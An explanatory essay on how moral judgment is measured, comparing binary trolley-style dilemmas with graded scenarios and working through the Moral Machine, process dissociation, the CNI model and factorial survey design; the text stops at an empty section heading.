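# Measuring moral judgment with graded scenarios instead of binary dilemmas

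## What scenario tests of moral judgment are

In a scenario test of moral judgment, a respondent gives a moral verdict on a described situation. Psychologists have long given such tests to people, and researchers now also give them to language models. The best-known scenario is the switch version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. The respondent is asked whether the bystander should pull the switch and can answer yes or no. Someone dies either way, and the story includes nothing about the bystander's character.

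*Morality on the road* (2025), a study of everyday driving, used eight versions of a story in which a parent is driving a child to school, running late, when the traffic light ahead turns yellow. The parent is caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up to beat the red light. The child gets to school on time or misses it after a minor accident, and nobody dies in any version. Respondents rated how acceptable the parent's conduct was from 1 to 10, so someone who found the driving a bit reckless but forgivable could answer with a 5 or a 6.

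The switch case is a *binary dilemma*, a scenario that allows only two answers, usually two harms of which the respondent must accept one. It is also a *sacrificial dilemma*, because harming one person would save more. The yellow-light case is a *graded scenario*, a test in which the answer, the situation or the available options vary by degrees. A *vignette* is one written, filmed or simulated version of a scenario, and the yellow-light scenario has eight. Most vignettes are a few sentences of text. De Freitas and Hafri (2024) point out in *Moral thin-slicing* that text can state fairly unambiguously who did what, which helps researchers isolate the factors behind a judgment.

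The trolley and traffic-light examples differ in subject as well as format. Psychologists tend to call any moral trade-off a dilemma, but Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, reserve the word for situations where there is a strong moral reason against every course of action and it is appropriate to feel torn. Missing a coffee date to help a child who has collapsed in the street does not count, and stopping at a yellow light presumably doesn't either. So if people respond differently to the two examples, the cause could be the answer scale, the amount of detail, or the deaths in the trolley story.

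### From a philosophical puzzle to 40 million clicks

*Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026) traces the trolley problem to Philippa Foot, who posed it in the *Oxford Review* in 1967, and its name to Judith Jarvis Thomson, who used it in *The Monist* in 1976. According to The Swaddle's *Would You Save 1 Life or 5?*, Foot was interested in the ethics of abortion, and Thomson created the footbridge version, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Both the footbridge and switch cases weigh five lives against one, but far fewer people accept pushing the man. In a survey of 70,000 people in 42 countries that The Swaddle reports, over 81% chose to sacrifice the one worker in the switch case, and a little more than half chose to push the man.

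Psychologists took up the cases in the early 2000s. According to Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, Joshua Greene and colleagues wrote vignettes in which an emotionally repellent act has a good result. In one, Crying Baby, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry, and the mother must decide whether to smother it to keep the soldiers from finding and killing everyone. Greene proposed that a fast emotional reaction drives people to refuse such acts and that slower, deliberate reasoning drives them to accept. This "dual-process" theory led to a very large literature on sacrificial dilemmas. The evidence for it is mixed. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite an experiment in which most people who chose the sacrifice after reflection had already chosen it when they had to answer quickly.

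*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study in this tradition. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories through a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw two pictures of a self-driving car that could not avoid a fatal crash, one showing the outcome if it stayed on course and the other if it swerved. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. Visitors were asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on one of the pictures. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy.

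Behind the pictures was a fairly elaborate design. Awad and colleagues varied nine things about the crash:

- the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status
- whether the groups were pedestrians or passengers
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- which group would survive if the car simply stayed on course

Visitors judged 13 crashes per session. One crash was entirely random. The other 12 came from about 26 million possibilities, with two crashes devoted to each of the six characteristics in the first line of the list. The remaining three features varied at random in every crash.

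The analysis then estimated how much each feature changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else. For age the figure was 0.49, meaning visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. If each crash in that comparison set a young group against an old one, visitors spared the young group 74.5% of the time and the old group 25.5%. Visitors also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

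Awad and colleagues acknowledge the design's limits. The visitors were volunteers, not a representative sample of any country, and the outcome of every crash was certain, unlike in real crashes. Visitors also could not say that the car should ignore age or status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attributed the apparent preference for unequal treatment to this omission.

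### Three senses of "graded"

"Graded" can describe three different parts of a test, so some tests are hard to classify as either graded or binary. The Moral Machine, for example, varies nine features of the situation but accepts only two answers.

One thing that can be graded is the answer, so that respondents rate an act on a scale instead of saying yes or no. For example, a researcher could present the switch case word for word, leaving the story just as stark, and ask respondents to rate from 1 to 10 how acceptable it is to pull the switch.

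A researcher can also change the situation in steps, by putting one worker on the side track, then two, then three, or change several features at once, as in the Moral Machine.

The last is the set of actions available to the person in the story. Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house, and that morning her father falls ill. She could keep the promise, go to her father, or carry boxes for an hour and then go to him. The third choice is a *compromise option*, an action that partly satisfies each of two conflicting moral demands. A bystander who can only flip a switch or leave it alone has no compromise option.

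These three features are independent, and studies combine them freely. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, showed people pairs of animated crashes and gave them a *forced choice*, meaning that they had to pick which of the two actions was more acceptable. They then asked how confident each person was in that choice, from 0 to 100. Infobae's *Un experimento reveló cómo la empatía cerebral podría guiar las decisiones morales* (2026) describes an experiment at Seoul National University that measured harm in seconds of exposure to cold water but still offered only two options. The 52 students chose between a long exposure for one person and shorter exposures for several people, which added up to more time in total.

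| Test | Answer | Situation | Courses of action in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch case, usual form | yes or no | fixed | two |
| Switch case with a rating | 1 to 10 | fixed | two |
| Moral Machine (Awad and colleagues) | forced choice | nine features vary | two |
| Animated crashes (Kallioinen and colleagues) | forced choice, plus confidence from 0 to 100 | viewpoint and type of driver vary | two |
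| Cold water (Infobae) | forced choice | harm comes in amounts | two |
| Yellow light (*Morality on the road*) | 1 to 10 | three features vary | two |
| Moving house (invented here) | any format | fixed | three, one of them a compromise |

None of the published tests in the table offers a compromise option, not even the yellow-light study, which has a graded answer and a graded situation.

A test can produce graded results without collecting graded answers. The Moral Machine's 0.49 for age comes entirely from forced choices, millions of which average out to a proportion. But a single forced choice doesn't show how close the decision was. A respondent with no doubts and one who nearly clicked the other picture leave the same record, so Kallioinen and colleagues added the confidence question to tell them apart.

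### What the answers could be measuring

Scenario tests of moral judgment can aim to measure a respondent's verdict on an act, what they say they would do, what they would actually do, or the reasoning behind their answer. For example, a respondent may say that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. Whether they say they would push him is a separate question, and so is whether they actually would if they were standing on a bridge with a trolley coming.

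*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) compared what people judge acceptable, what they say they would do, and what they do in the footbridge case, with a simulation standing in for real behaviour. Twenty people read the case as text; 20% called pushing morally acceptable and 10% said they would do it. Another twenty wore a virtual reality headset and stood on a simulated bridge behind a large man. They had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing, and 70% pushed.

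The percentages correspond to 4, 2 and 14 people out of 20. The gap between "acceptable" and "I would do it" is two people, which is no evidence of a difference. The gap between 4 and 14 is much too large to be due to chance, but the headset group also heard the victims shouting and a voice telling them that they could push the man, so more had changed than what was being measured. Pushing a cartoon man with a joystick is also still different from pushing a real one.

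Experiments can use real stakes if the stakes are small. The Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, in *Pilih Kepentingan Banyak Orang atau Hak Individu?*, reports on an experiment with real money in which participants could take one dollar from one person so that five others received a dollar each. About 69% of 321 American adults took the dollar. Their scores on a questionnaire about utilitarian views did not predict who would take it. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring behaviour from stated opinions, although taking a dollar from a stranger is a very mild sacrifice and may have little to do with killing someone.

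Most studies measure only judgments. *Morality on the road* states that it tests moral judgment, not decision-making. It asks respondents to assess what a stranger did at a traffic light, but not what they do there themselves.

Moral reasoning is the hardest thing for a scenario test to measure. *Moral judgment* is the verdict on a case, and *moral reasoning* is the process of finding and weighing the considerations that support a verdict. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane divide this process into the values a person brings to a dilemma and the psychological steps that turn them into a verdict. Awad and colleagues note that a Moral Machine visitor might weigh all nine features or just follow a rule, such as always letting the car drive on. Visitors using either method can click the same picture for a given crash, and the click records only their verdict.

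### Factors, effects and validity

A *factor* is a feature that the researcher varies across vignettes, and its *levels* are the values it takes. In the yellow-light scenario, the parent's character is a factor with two levels, caring and abusive. A *factorial design* combines the levels of all the factors so that the researcher can separate the factors' effects. Three factors with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 vignettes, which are the eight versions of the yellow-light story.

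A *main effect* is a factor's average effect on the answers, and an *interaction* is the extent to which that effect depends on another factor. Four average ratings from the yellow-light scenario show both. When the parent was abusive, respondents rated stopping at the light 4.67 and speeding up 2.87, a difference of 1.80 points. When the parent was caring, they rated stopping 7.77 and speeding up 4.59, a difference of 3.18. The main effect of stopping is the average of the two differences, about 2.5 points. The interaction is the gap between them, about 1.4 points. Respondents gave a caring parent more credit than an abusive one for obeying the law, which a test with only one version of the parent could not have shown.

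*Reliability* is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it. If a respondent gives the parent an 8 on Monday and a 3 on Friday without having changed their mind, the rating is unreliable.

*Internal validity* is the degree to which the factor under study, and nothing else, produced the difference in the answers. If the scenario with the abusive parent also had heavier traffic, a lower rating could be due to the traffic.

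*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is named for. If a Moral Machine visitor always lets the car drive on, the answers are perfectly reliable, but nobody could learn from them how the visitor values young and old lives.

*External validity* is the degree to which results hold outside the test, in other situations or in real behaviour. Awad and colleagues claim some external validity for the Moral Machine because countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to the American ones (a correlation of 0.49). This support is limited because it links one set of stated preferences to another, not to what people do on the road.

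Psychologists also use the term *ecological validity*, which is roughly how closely a test resembles the situations people actually meet. Dario Cecchini and Veljko Dubljević, who helped to develop the yellow-light scenario, object to trolley dilemmas mainly because they lack it. In NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* (2023), Cecchini calls trolley-like crashes unrealistic and says drivers do have to decide whether to speed, run a red light, or pull over for an ambulance.

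### "Utilitarian" and "deontological" answers

Psychologists borrowed two terms from moral philosophy to name the options in a sacrificial dilemma. Smothering the baby or pushing the man is the "utilitarian" answer, and refusing is the "deontological" one. In philosophy, utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare taken together. Deontological theories hold that duties and rights limit what one may do, even for a better outcome.

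The labels "utilitarian" and "deontologist" are convenient for naming answers but often describe people poorly. Someone who approves of the switch but rejects the push, a very common combination, would have to be a utilitarian in one case and a deontologist in the other. Most philosophers think that pulling the switch is right, according to Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, and many of those philosophers reject utilitarianism. A person can also give the "utilitarian" answer without caring much about anyone's welfare. Francis and colleagues cite earlier findings that people with strong psychopathic traits are more willing to say they would carry out the sacrifice, though not more inclined to call it acceptable. In Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Paul Conway, who defends using dilemmas to study the processes behind moral judgment, grants that they do not show whether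 ordinary people are utilitarians or deontologists.

Some answers are neither utilitarian nor deontological. In the cold-water experiment, 59% of the decisions spared the one person who would have suffered most but increased the suffering overall. On average, the students added 68 seconds of cold water to the group's total, which a utilitarian would have kept down. They also didn't simply refuse to inflict harm, as the experimenters thought a deontologist would. Infobae reports that the experimenters called the pattern Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to whoever is worst off.

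## What a binary dilemma leaves mixed together

The labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" fit people badly partly because very different respondents can give the same answer to a sacrificial dilemma. Critics also complain that the story is silly. A more believable story would fix that, but the answers would be just as ambiguous. Removing the ambiguity requires more than one version of the dilemma.

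### Three kinds of realism

Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, doubt that answers to trolley problems reveal much about how people judge other moral situations. They distinguish three kinds of realism. A study has experimental realism if people take it seriously, mundane realism if its events resemble ones they might meet in daily life, and psychological realism if they think about the case as they would about a real one.

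The trolley problem did poorly on all three in their small studies. They gave 84 psychology students either the switch or the footbridge case. The footbridge case is supposed to horrify people, but 63% of the students who read it found it at least a little funny, compared with 33% of those who read the switch case.

On a seven-point scale, 223 people recruited through MTurk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, rated the mundane realism of several stories. The footbridge case averaged 3.5 and the switch case 3.9. Short questions about abortion and gay marriage scored about 6.5, but they aren't really the same kind of dilemma. The Heinz dilemma, an older standard in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife, is a fairer comparison and scored 4.8.

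The test of psychological realism relied on people's tendency to keep their distance from those who disagree with them about morality. Bauman and colleagues asked 48 people how comfortable they would be having someone who gave the opposite trolley answer as, say, a roommate or a doctor. People with stronger moral convictions reported more discomfort, but only if they found the story comparatively realistic. The sample is too small for this to be strong evidence, but in principle psychological realism matters most. Geneticists can learn about humans from fruit flies because DNA works in much the same way in both, but fruit flies are no use for studying human bones because they have none. Likewise, a strange story is acceptable if it triggers the same processes as ordinary moral judgment.

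Researchers can ask participants whether they believed the story and drop those who did not. When Greene and colleagues did this in 2009, 5% of participants in one study and 12% in another said they couldn't take the description seriously. But among those who remained, doubts about whether the action would have the stated result still affected the answers. Many participants also know the cases already. Bauman and colleagues asked 70 psychology students, and 64% recognised the switch problem.

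### One conflict among several

Even a believable sacrificial dilemma would be a narrow test of utilitarianism. In *Switching Tracks?*, Everett and Kahane (2020) accept that such dilemmas resemble hard choices in medicine and war, but object to what psychologists infer from the answers. Utilitarianism conflicts with common morality in several places. It permits harming some people for a greater good, which Everett and Kahane call *instrumental harm*, and this is the only conflict the trolley problem tests. It also requires giving everyone's welfare equal weight, so that a stranger abroad counts as much as one's own child. They call this *impartial beneficence* and consider it more central to the theory.

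People who approve of sacrificing one person to save five are not especially likely to think that they should give up their own money for distant strangers. Empathic people are less willing than others to approve of the sacrifice, but more willing to endorse impartial beneficence. A psychologist could therefore conclude that empathy makes people less utilitarian or more utilitarian, depending on whether the study used only trolley problems or only questions about charity.

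A "yes" to the trolley problem is weaker evidence of utilitarianism than it looks. Classical utilitarianism *requires* sacrificing one person to save two, or 50 to save 52, but a respondent who accepts one death to prevent five may think only that the sacrifice is permissible. Nearly every ethical theory also agrees that saving more lives is better. Everett and Kahane therefore prefer to call the answer "pro-sacrificial", which describes the verdict without guessing at the reason for it. The objection is about construct validity, since a sacrificial dilemma may be a decent measure of attitudes to instrumental harm but a poor measure of utilitarianism.

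### What simple cases are good for

Simple dilemmas are useful because a researcher can change one detail and see whether people's answers change. The number of deaths, for example, can't explain why people answer the switch and footbridge cases differently, because it is the same in both. But the cases differ in several ways. The footbridge case involves physical force, and the man's death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Researchers wrote intermediate versions to separate these features and found that people object most when the killing is both intended and done by physical force.

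Short cases are also easy to repeat. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) cites a study in which people in 45 countries judged the two cases. In every country, support for the sacrifice was higher in the switch case. Such a study would have been much harder with stories that depend on local institutions.

Bauman and colleagues want to keep sacrificial trade-offs but put them in more believable stories, about product safety, layoffs or scarce medical resources. Several researchers have since taken dilemmas from real events. One set includes a dilemma based on Kent Brantly, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Liberia in 2014. People in the United States argued over whether bringing him home for treatment would put others at risk. Other dilemmas in the set are based on the beheading of the journalist James Foley and the use of torture to find an abducted child. The Covid-19 pandemic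 raised similar dilemmas, such as whether to take a ventilator from one patient to save two others.

When a scenario includes more context, respondents may have followed the news story it draws on, or know enough about hospitals to think of a solution the researcher didn't intend. Greater realism may therefore improve external validity but reduce internal validity.

### Two confounds that realism leaves in place

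Suppose a respondent says that the doctor should move the ventilator. She has chosen the "utilitarian" option, which leaves more survivors, and in the same answer she has set aside the norm against killing a patient. Because she can't do one without the other, we can't tell from her answer whether she cares strongly about the two patients or objects only weakly to killing the one.

The other confound is that "yes" means acting and "no" means not acting. People tend to judge harm from an action more harshly than the same harm from inaction, a tendency known as *omission bias*. Someone reluctant to intervene in anything will say "no" to the ventilator, and that answer will look like respect for a moral norm.

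Gawronski and Ng show the difference with a changed footbridge case. The man is about to fall in front of the trolley by accident, which would stop it and save the five, and a bystander could grab his arm. Following the norm now requires acting, while saving the most lives requires doing nothing. Two people who would both refuse to push the man in the ordinary case may respond differently here. One who would not grab his arm has chosen inaction both times, while one who would grab it has followed the norm both times.

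The best-known example is the link between psychopathic traits and "utilitarian" answers. People with these traits might choose to kill one person to save five because they are unusually concerned about the five, unusually untroubled by killing the one, or unusually ready to act. The first explanation is unlikely given what psychologists know about psychopathy, but an ordinary sacrificial dilemma can't rule it out.

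### Process dissociation

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced a partial solution called *process dissociation*, adapted from memory research. They added dilemmas in which the harm outweighs the benefit. For example, a doctor could give a treatment that will kill some patients but save many others. In the added version, the treatment kills just as many people but only shortens a mild illness. Someone who cares about outcomes should accept the treatment only in the first case, while someone who objects to the harm itself should refuse it in both.

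Suppose respondents reject the harm in 53% of answers when it would save more people and in 78% when it would not. The outcome score, U, is the difference, 0.25. The harm-rejection score, D, is the share of rejections among the answers that outcomes didn't determine, or 0.53 / (1 − 0.25), which is about 0.71.

Process dissociation measures concern for outcomes (U) separately from refusal to harm (D), which can reveal effects that an ordinary dilemma hides. For example, people who consider being moral central to who they are tend to score high on both. In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma the two tendencies cancel out, so these people look like everyone else. But refusing the harm always means doing nothing in these scenarios, so D still mixes respect for the norm against harm with a preference for inaction.

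### The CNI model

The *CNI model*, which Gawronski and colleagues published in 2017, adds dilemmas in which the norm requires action. Each story has four variants in a two-by-two design that varies whether the benefits of acting outweigh the harms and whether a norm forbids or requires the action. The model estimates three quantities from the answers: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I).

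In one of the stories, the respondent is the director of a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign student with an immune deficiency has caught a rare virus. In two of the four variants, the director could give the student a medication that stops the virus from spreading but will kill her. In the other two, the student will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which could spread the virus. In each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one variant and causes stomach cramps in the other.

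| Possible action | The virus causes | Norm | Benefits of acting | Predicted share choosing action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give the fatal medication | deaths | forbids action | above costs | 0.469 |
| give the fatal medication | cramps | forbids action | below costs | 0.219 |
| send her home | cramps | requires action | above costs | 0.732 |
| send her home | deaths | requires action | below costs | 0.482 |

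The last column is a worked example with C = 0.25, N = 0.35 and I = 0.55. The shares follow from a *processing tree*, a series of forks with a probability at each:

1. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences.
2. If it does not, then with probability N it follows the norm.
3. If it follows neither, then with probability I the respondent chooses inaction, and otherwise action.

Let R be the probability that an answer reaches the last fork and comes out as action. Then R = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), which in the example is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.219. The predicted shares choosing action are:

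- norm forbids, benefits above costs: C + R = 0.250 + 0.219 = 0.469
- norm forbids, benefits below costs: R = 0.219
- norm requires, benefits above costs: C + (1 − C)N + R = 0.250 + 0.263 + 0.219 = 0.732
- norm requires, benefits below costs: (1 − C)N + R = 0.263 + 0.219 = 0.482

In the second line, for instance, both the consequences and the norm favour inaction, so respondents who choose to act are following neither.

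A researcher works backwards from the shares to find C, N and I. Subtracting the second share from the first gives C = 0.469 − 0.219 = 0.250. Subtracting the second from the fourth gives (1 − C)N = 0.263, so N = 0.263 / 0.75 = 0.35. Dividing the second share by (1 − C)(1 − N) gives 1 − I = 0.219 / 0.4875 = 0.45, so I = 0.55. Real answers rarely fit exactly, so researchers use software to find the values that bring the predicted shares as close as possible to the observed ones.

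The model uses three unknowns to explain four shares, which leaves one check on it. The benefits of acting should make the same difference under both kinds of norm, and here the difference is 0.250 for each (0.469 − 0.219 and 0.732 − 0.482). If the two differences were far apart in real data, the model would fit badly. Gawronski and Ng report that it has fitted adequately in most studies.

Process dissociation cannot separate sensitivity to norms (N) from a general preference for inaction (I), because it uses only the two variants in which the norm forbids action. In the example, those variants give D = 0.71. In CNI terms, D equals N + (1 − N)I, or 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.55. A respondent with no sensitivity to norms and an I of 0.71 would get the same D.

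The order of the forks in the tree is arbitrary. If the norm comes first, the same four shares give N = 0.26 and C = 0.34, and I stays at 0.55. So the original values, N = 0.35 and C = 0.25, don't show that these respondents care more about norms than about consequences. Comparisons between groups seem safer. Gawronski and Ng report that a reanalysis of the original CNI studies with the norm first reproduced all of those studies' results.

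### How stable the scores are

The first set of CNI dilemmas had 24 dilemmas, made from six stories with four variants each, and a later set had twice as many. When 195 American MTurk workers took the test twice, one month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.81 for C, 0.84 for N and 0.41 for I. The correlations for C and N are high for a measure of this kind. The correlation for I is too low to conclude much about an individual from their score, though I scores may be reliable enough for comparing large groups.

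The weakness of I makes sense because it is calculated from few answers. In the equations, I is the share of inaction among answers that go against both the norm and the consequences. With the example values, a respondent who answers 24 dilemmas would give about three such answers, and someone who gives none has no measurable I. Even if a score is stable, it may not predict what people do.

### What the separation shows

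Using the four variants changes the conclusion about psychopathy. Gawronski and Ng pooled the available studies and found that people with more psychopathic traits scored lower on all three parameters, with correlations of −0.45 for N, −0.16 for I and −0.15 for C. If anything, these people were less sensitive to the greater good than other people were.

A group that cares less about consequences can still choose the "utilitarian" option more often on a trolley problem. The respondents in the worked example choose the sacrifice 46.9% of the time in the standard case, where the norm forbids action but the benefits of acting exceed the costs. Suppose another group has C = 0.20, N = 0.10 and I = 0.50. Its share is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.56, or 56%. The share is higher because norms and a preference for inaction together deter this group much less.

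The confounds can also hide a difference between the answers to two questions. Respondents who say what they *would do* show less sensitivity to norms than those who judge whether the act is *acceptable* (a correlation of −0.15), and a stronger preference for inaction (0.22). In a standard sacrificial dilemma, these effects can offset each other, because lower sensitivity to norms makes "yes" more likely while a stronger preference for inaction makes it less likely. A study may therefore find no difference between the two questions.

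These results partly undermine Greene's dual-process theory. If deliberation leads people to accept the sacrifice, more reflection should go with a higher C. It does, but the correlation is only 0.08. Reflection also correlates with a higher N, at 0.12, which the theory can't explain. Both correlations are too small for me to base a new theory on them.

Everett and Kahane's argument is better supported. Neither agreement with impartial beneficence on a questionnaire (−0.07) nor agreement with instrumental harm (0.06) correlated reliably with C. Gawronski and Ng object that impartial beneficence matters for dilemma answers because it is associated with a slightly lower I (−0.14). But that correlation is weak, involves the least reliable of the three scores, and doesn't show that the dilemmas capture impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

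### Do the four variants measure what they are meant to?

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, reject separating a preference for inaction from deontology. "First, do no harm" is a deontological rule, and a person who follows it consistently will seem to prefer inaction. On their view, if reluctance to act leads people to refuse the push, it explains their deontological answer rather than contaminating it. This part of the dispute is largely about terminology, since Gawronski and Ng agree that both N and I can count as deontological. They keep the two apart because different factors affect them.

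The objection about norm strength is harder to answer. In one CNI story, the respondent is a surgeon who could kill a patient to get organs for others. In the reversed version, another surgeon is about to do this and the respondent could stop him. Baron and Goodwin argue that the norm against killing a patient is much stronger than the norm requiring a surgeon to stop a colleague from doing so. If so, people might act less often in the reversed version even without a general preference for inaction.

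A researcher can't detect this from the equations. Suppose respondents have no preference between action and inaction, so I = 0.50, but follow prohibitions with probability 0.415 and duties to act with probability 0.285. With C still at 0.25, the four predicted shares exactly match the table. A researcher who assumed a single N would get the original values and report a slight preference for inaction that doesn't exist.

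Gawronski and Ng reply that the model does allow for such an asymmetry, because it shows up in the I parameter. That is true, but it means I is not purely a preference for inaction. They also accept that unequal norms could distort the scores. Other researchers tried to estimate the strength of duties to act and prohibitions separately by letting respondents skip dilemmas. They found that duties to act had more influence, the reverse of what critics expected. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the skip option itself distorted the answers, since 74% of the skips were on variants where norm and consequences conflict.

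Baron and Goodwin also question whether respondents read the stories as the researchers intended. In one of the original CNI studies, when the norm and the consequences favoured the same option, about 30% of answers went against both. These are the answers that determine I. Baron and Goodwin gave 100 people five stories, two of them from the original set, each in four variants, and asked which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either one.

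For the two original stories, 26% to 40% of answers went against both considerations as the researchers had classified them. When Baron and Goodwin used each respondent's own classification, the figure fell to between 4% and 9%. Some respondents had rewritten the virus story. One would have flown in specialists from the student's home country, and another would have put her in quarantine, a compromise the dilemma doesn't offer. Respondents classified and answered each case on the same page, so some may have adjusted their classification to fit their answer, but I doubt this explains the whole drop.

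Gawronski replies that the parameters describe patterns of answers, not what anyone was thinking. A respondent can conform to a rule without consciously following it, so it matters only whether the answers change when the researchers change the norm or the consequences, not whether she would classify the case as they do. A check of each story found that the answers did change, except that changing the norm did not change them in a story about paying ransom for an abducted journalist. The researchers recommended dropping that story.

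This keeps the model usable as a description but makes its scores less interesting. If N means only that answers shift between two sets of vignettes, a high N no longer shows that someone cares about moral norms. A low N is ambiguous too. Baron and Goodwin point out that men may score lower than women on N because they pay less attention to everything. The same explanation could apply to the psychopathy result. Someone who answered at random would choose action half the time in every variant, which gives C = 0, N = 0 and I = 0.50. A group with more careless respondents would therefore tend to score lower on both C and N. Researchers can reduce the problem by checking for attention, asking respondents how they understood each case, and testing whether a result holds across stories.

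### When a single binary dilemma is enough

A single binary dilemma is enough to measure the verdict itself, such as how many people in a country would accept pushing the man, or whether different wording changes that number. It can also show that a factor has some effect. But it is a poor basis for explaining why two groups differ or for calling one of them more utilitarian.

To answer those questions, the researcher needs to vary the norm and the consequences independently, as the CNI dilemmas do. Crossing these factors removes the two confounds even though every answer is still a yes or a no, at least to the extent that respondents read the variants as intended. A rating scale alone would not remove them, because a respondent who rates pushing the man 7 out of 10 has still favoured the better outcome, breaking the norm and taking action all at once.

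## Choosing the factors and writing the vignettes

The CNI dilemmas cross norms with consequences, but a researcher can cross any features that might affect a moral verdict. Sociologists call this method the *factorial survey*, a factorial design run as a survey in which respondents usually rate each vignette they read. Peter Rossi developed it in the 1970s, Guillermina Jasso refined its statistics, and Katrin Auspurg and Thomas Hinz published a textbook on it in 2015.

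There are seven steps:

1. Pick the factors from a theory of what matters to the judgment.
2. Choose the levels of each factor.
3. Combine every level with every other.
4. Remove combinations that could not happen.
5. Write the text so that only the intended feature changes.
6. Pretest the vignettes.
7. Assign them to respondents.

### Factors from a theory

A theory helps narrow the endless list of possible factors. The yellow-light study took its three factors from the *Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model*, which Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed in 2014. The model holds that people reach a moral judgment by quickly evaluating a person's character and intentions (the agent), what the person does (the deed), and how things turn out (the consequence). These components correspond to three families of moral theory: virtue ethics (which is about character), deontology, and consequentialism.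 The model predicts a positive judgment if all three components are good and a negative one if all three are bad. Its predictions for mixed cases are much less definite, because it doesn't fix in advance how much each component counts.

*Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) reports the first direct tests of the model, which used two stories. In one, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. The versions differ in whether the man has been loyal to his wife or cheating on her, whether he tells her the truth about the doctor's suspicion or lies, and whether, two weeks later, it turns out to be a false alarm or he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms.

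In the other story, a jewel thief has hijacked a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the stolen jewels. He either calms the thief down or cripples him with a blow to the neck, and the pilot and four passengers either survive or die.

The table shows how many points the good version of each component added to the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10.

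| Story | Versions each respondent read | Respondents | Character | Deed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | all eight | 525 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Syphilis | one | 786 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Plane | one | 786 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

All nine effects are in the direction the model predicts. This is only modest support for the model, since few theories would predict the opposite, for example that lying to his wife makes a man's conduct more acceptable. The relative sizes of the effects are more interesting but harder to interpret.

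### Levels

The deed mattered most in the syphilis story and the outcome mattered most on the plane. Dubljević and colleagues suggest that the higher stakes on the plane, or some other difference between the stories, might explain this. The choice of outcome levels alone could explain it. On the plane, the outcome ranges from everyone being saved to five deaths, while in the syphilis story it ranges from a false alarm to a curable disease. If the man had infected his wife with something fatal, the outcome would presumably have counted for more.

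The size of a factor's effect depends on how far apart its levels are. Neither story can therefore show that deeds matter more than outcomes in general. A story can only show, for example, that changing the deed from lying to telling the truth moved the ratings more than changing the outcome from illness to a false alarm.

Two levels of a factor are enough to detect an effect, but a third can show its shape. For example, the woman who has promised to help a friend move house might learn that day that her father has a cold, a broken wrist or a suspected heart attack. Approval of her going to him might rise steadily with the severity of his condition, or it might jump at the broken wrist and then stay flat.

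Her action can also have three levels, with an hour of carrying boxes as the middle one. This is a simple way to include a compromise when respondents only rate what someone else did.

### Crossing the levels and removing the impossible

Kleinewiese (2021), in *New Methodical Findings on D-Efficient Factorial Survey Designs*, calls the set of all possible combinations the *vignette universe*. In the full universe, the factors are uncorrelated (the design is *orthogonal*), so the researcher can separate their effects. Each level also appears equally often (the levels are *balanced*), which makes the estimates more precise.

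Removing impossible combinations damages both properties. Suppose the father has either a cold or a suspected heart attack, and either a neighbour or a team of paramedics is with him. Paramedics are unlikely to stay with a man who has a cold, so the researcher deletes that combination and keeps the other three. The paramedics then appear only with the suspected heart attack, and the two factors correlate at 0.5.

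Researchers measure the damage with an index called *D-efficiency*:

D-efficiency = (100 / n) × |X′X|^(1/p)

Here n is the number of vignettes, and X is a table with one row per vignette and one column for each of the p quantities to estimate, which here are the overall average and two main effects. The bars stand for the determinant, a single number that shrinks as the columns become more correlated. With levels coded as −1 and +1, the complete set of four vignettes has a determinant of 64, so its D-efficiency is (100 / 4) × 64^(1/3) = 100, the maximum. The remaining three vignettes have a determinant of 16, so D-efficiency falls to (100 / 3) × 16^(1/3) = 84. Kleinewiese treats values above 90 as adequate.

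Keeping the odd combination has a drawback too. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig (2009), in *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design*, found that respondents took fewer factors into account when vignettes were implausible or very complex. Their answers were as consistent as before, so a researcher who checked only for consistency would have missed the problem. Changing a level is usually better than deleting a combination. If the father's sister replaces the paramedics, all four vignettes make sense.

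### When there are too many vignettes

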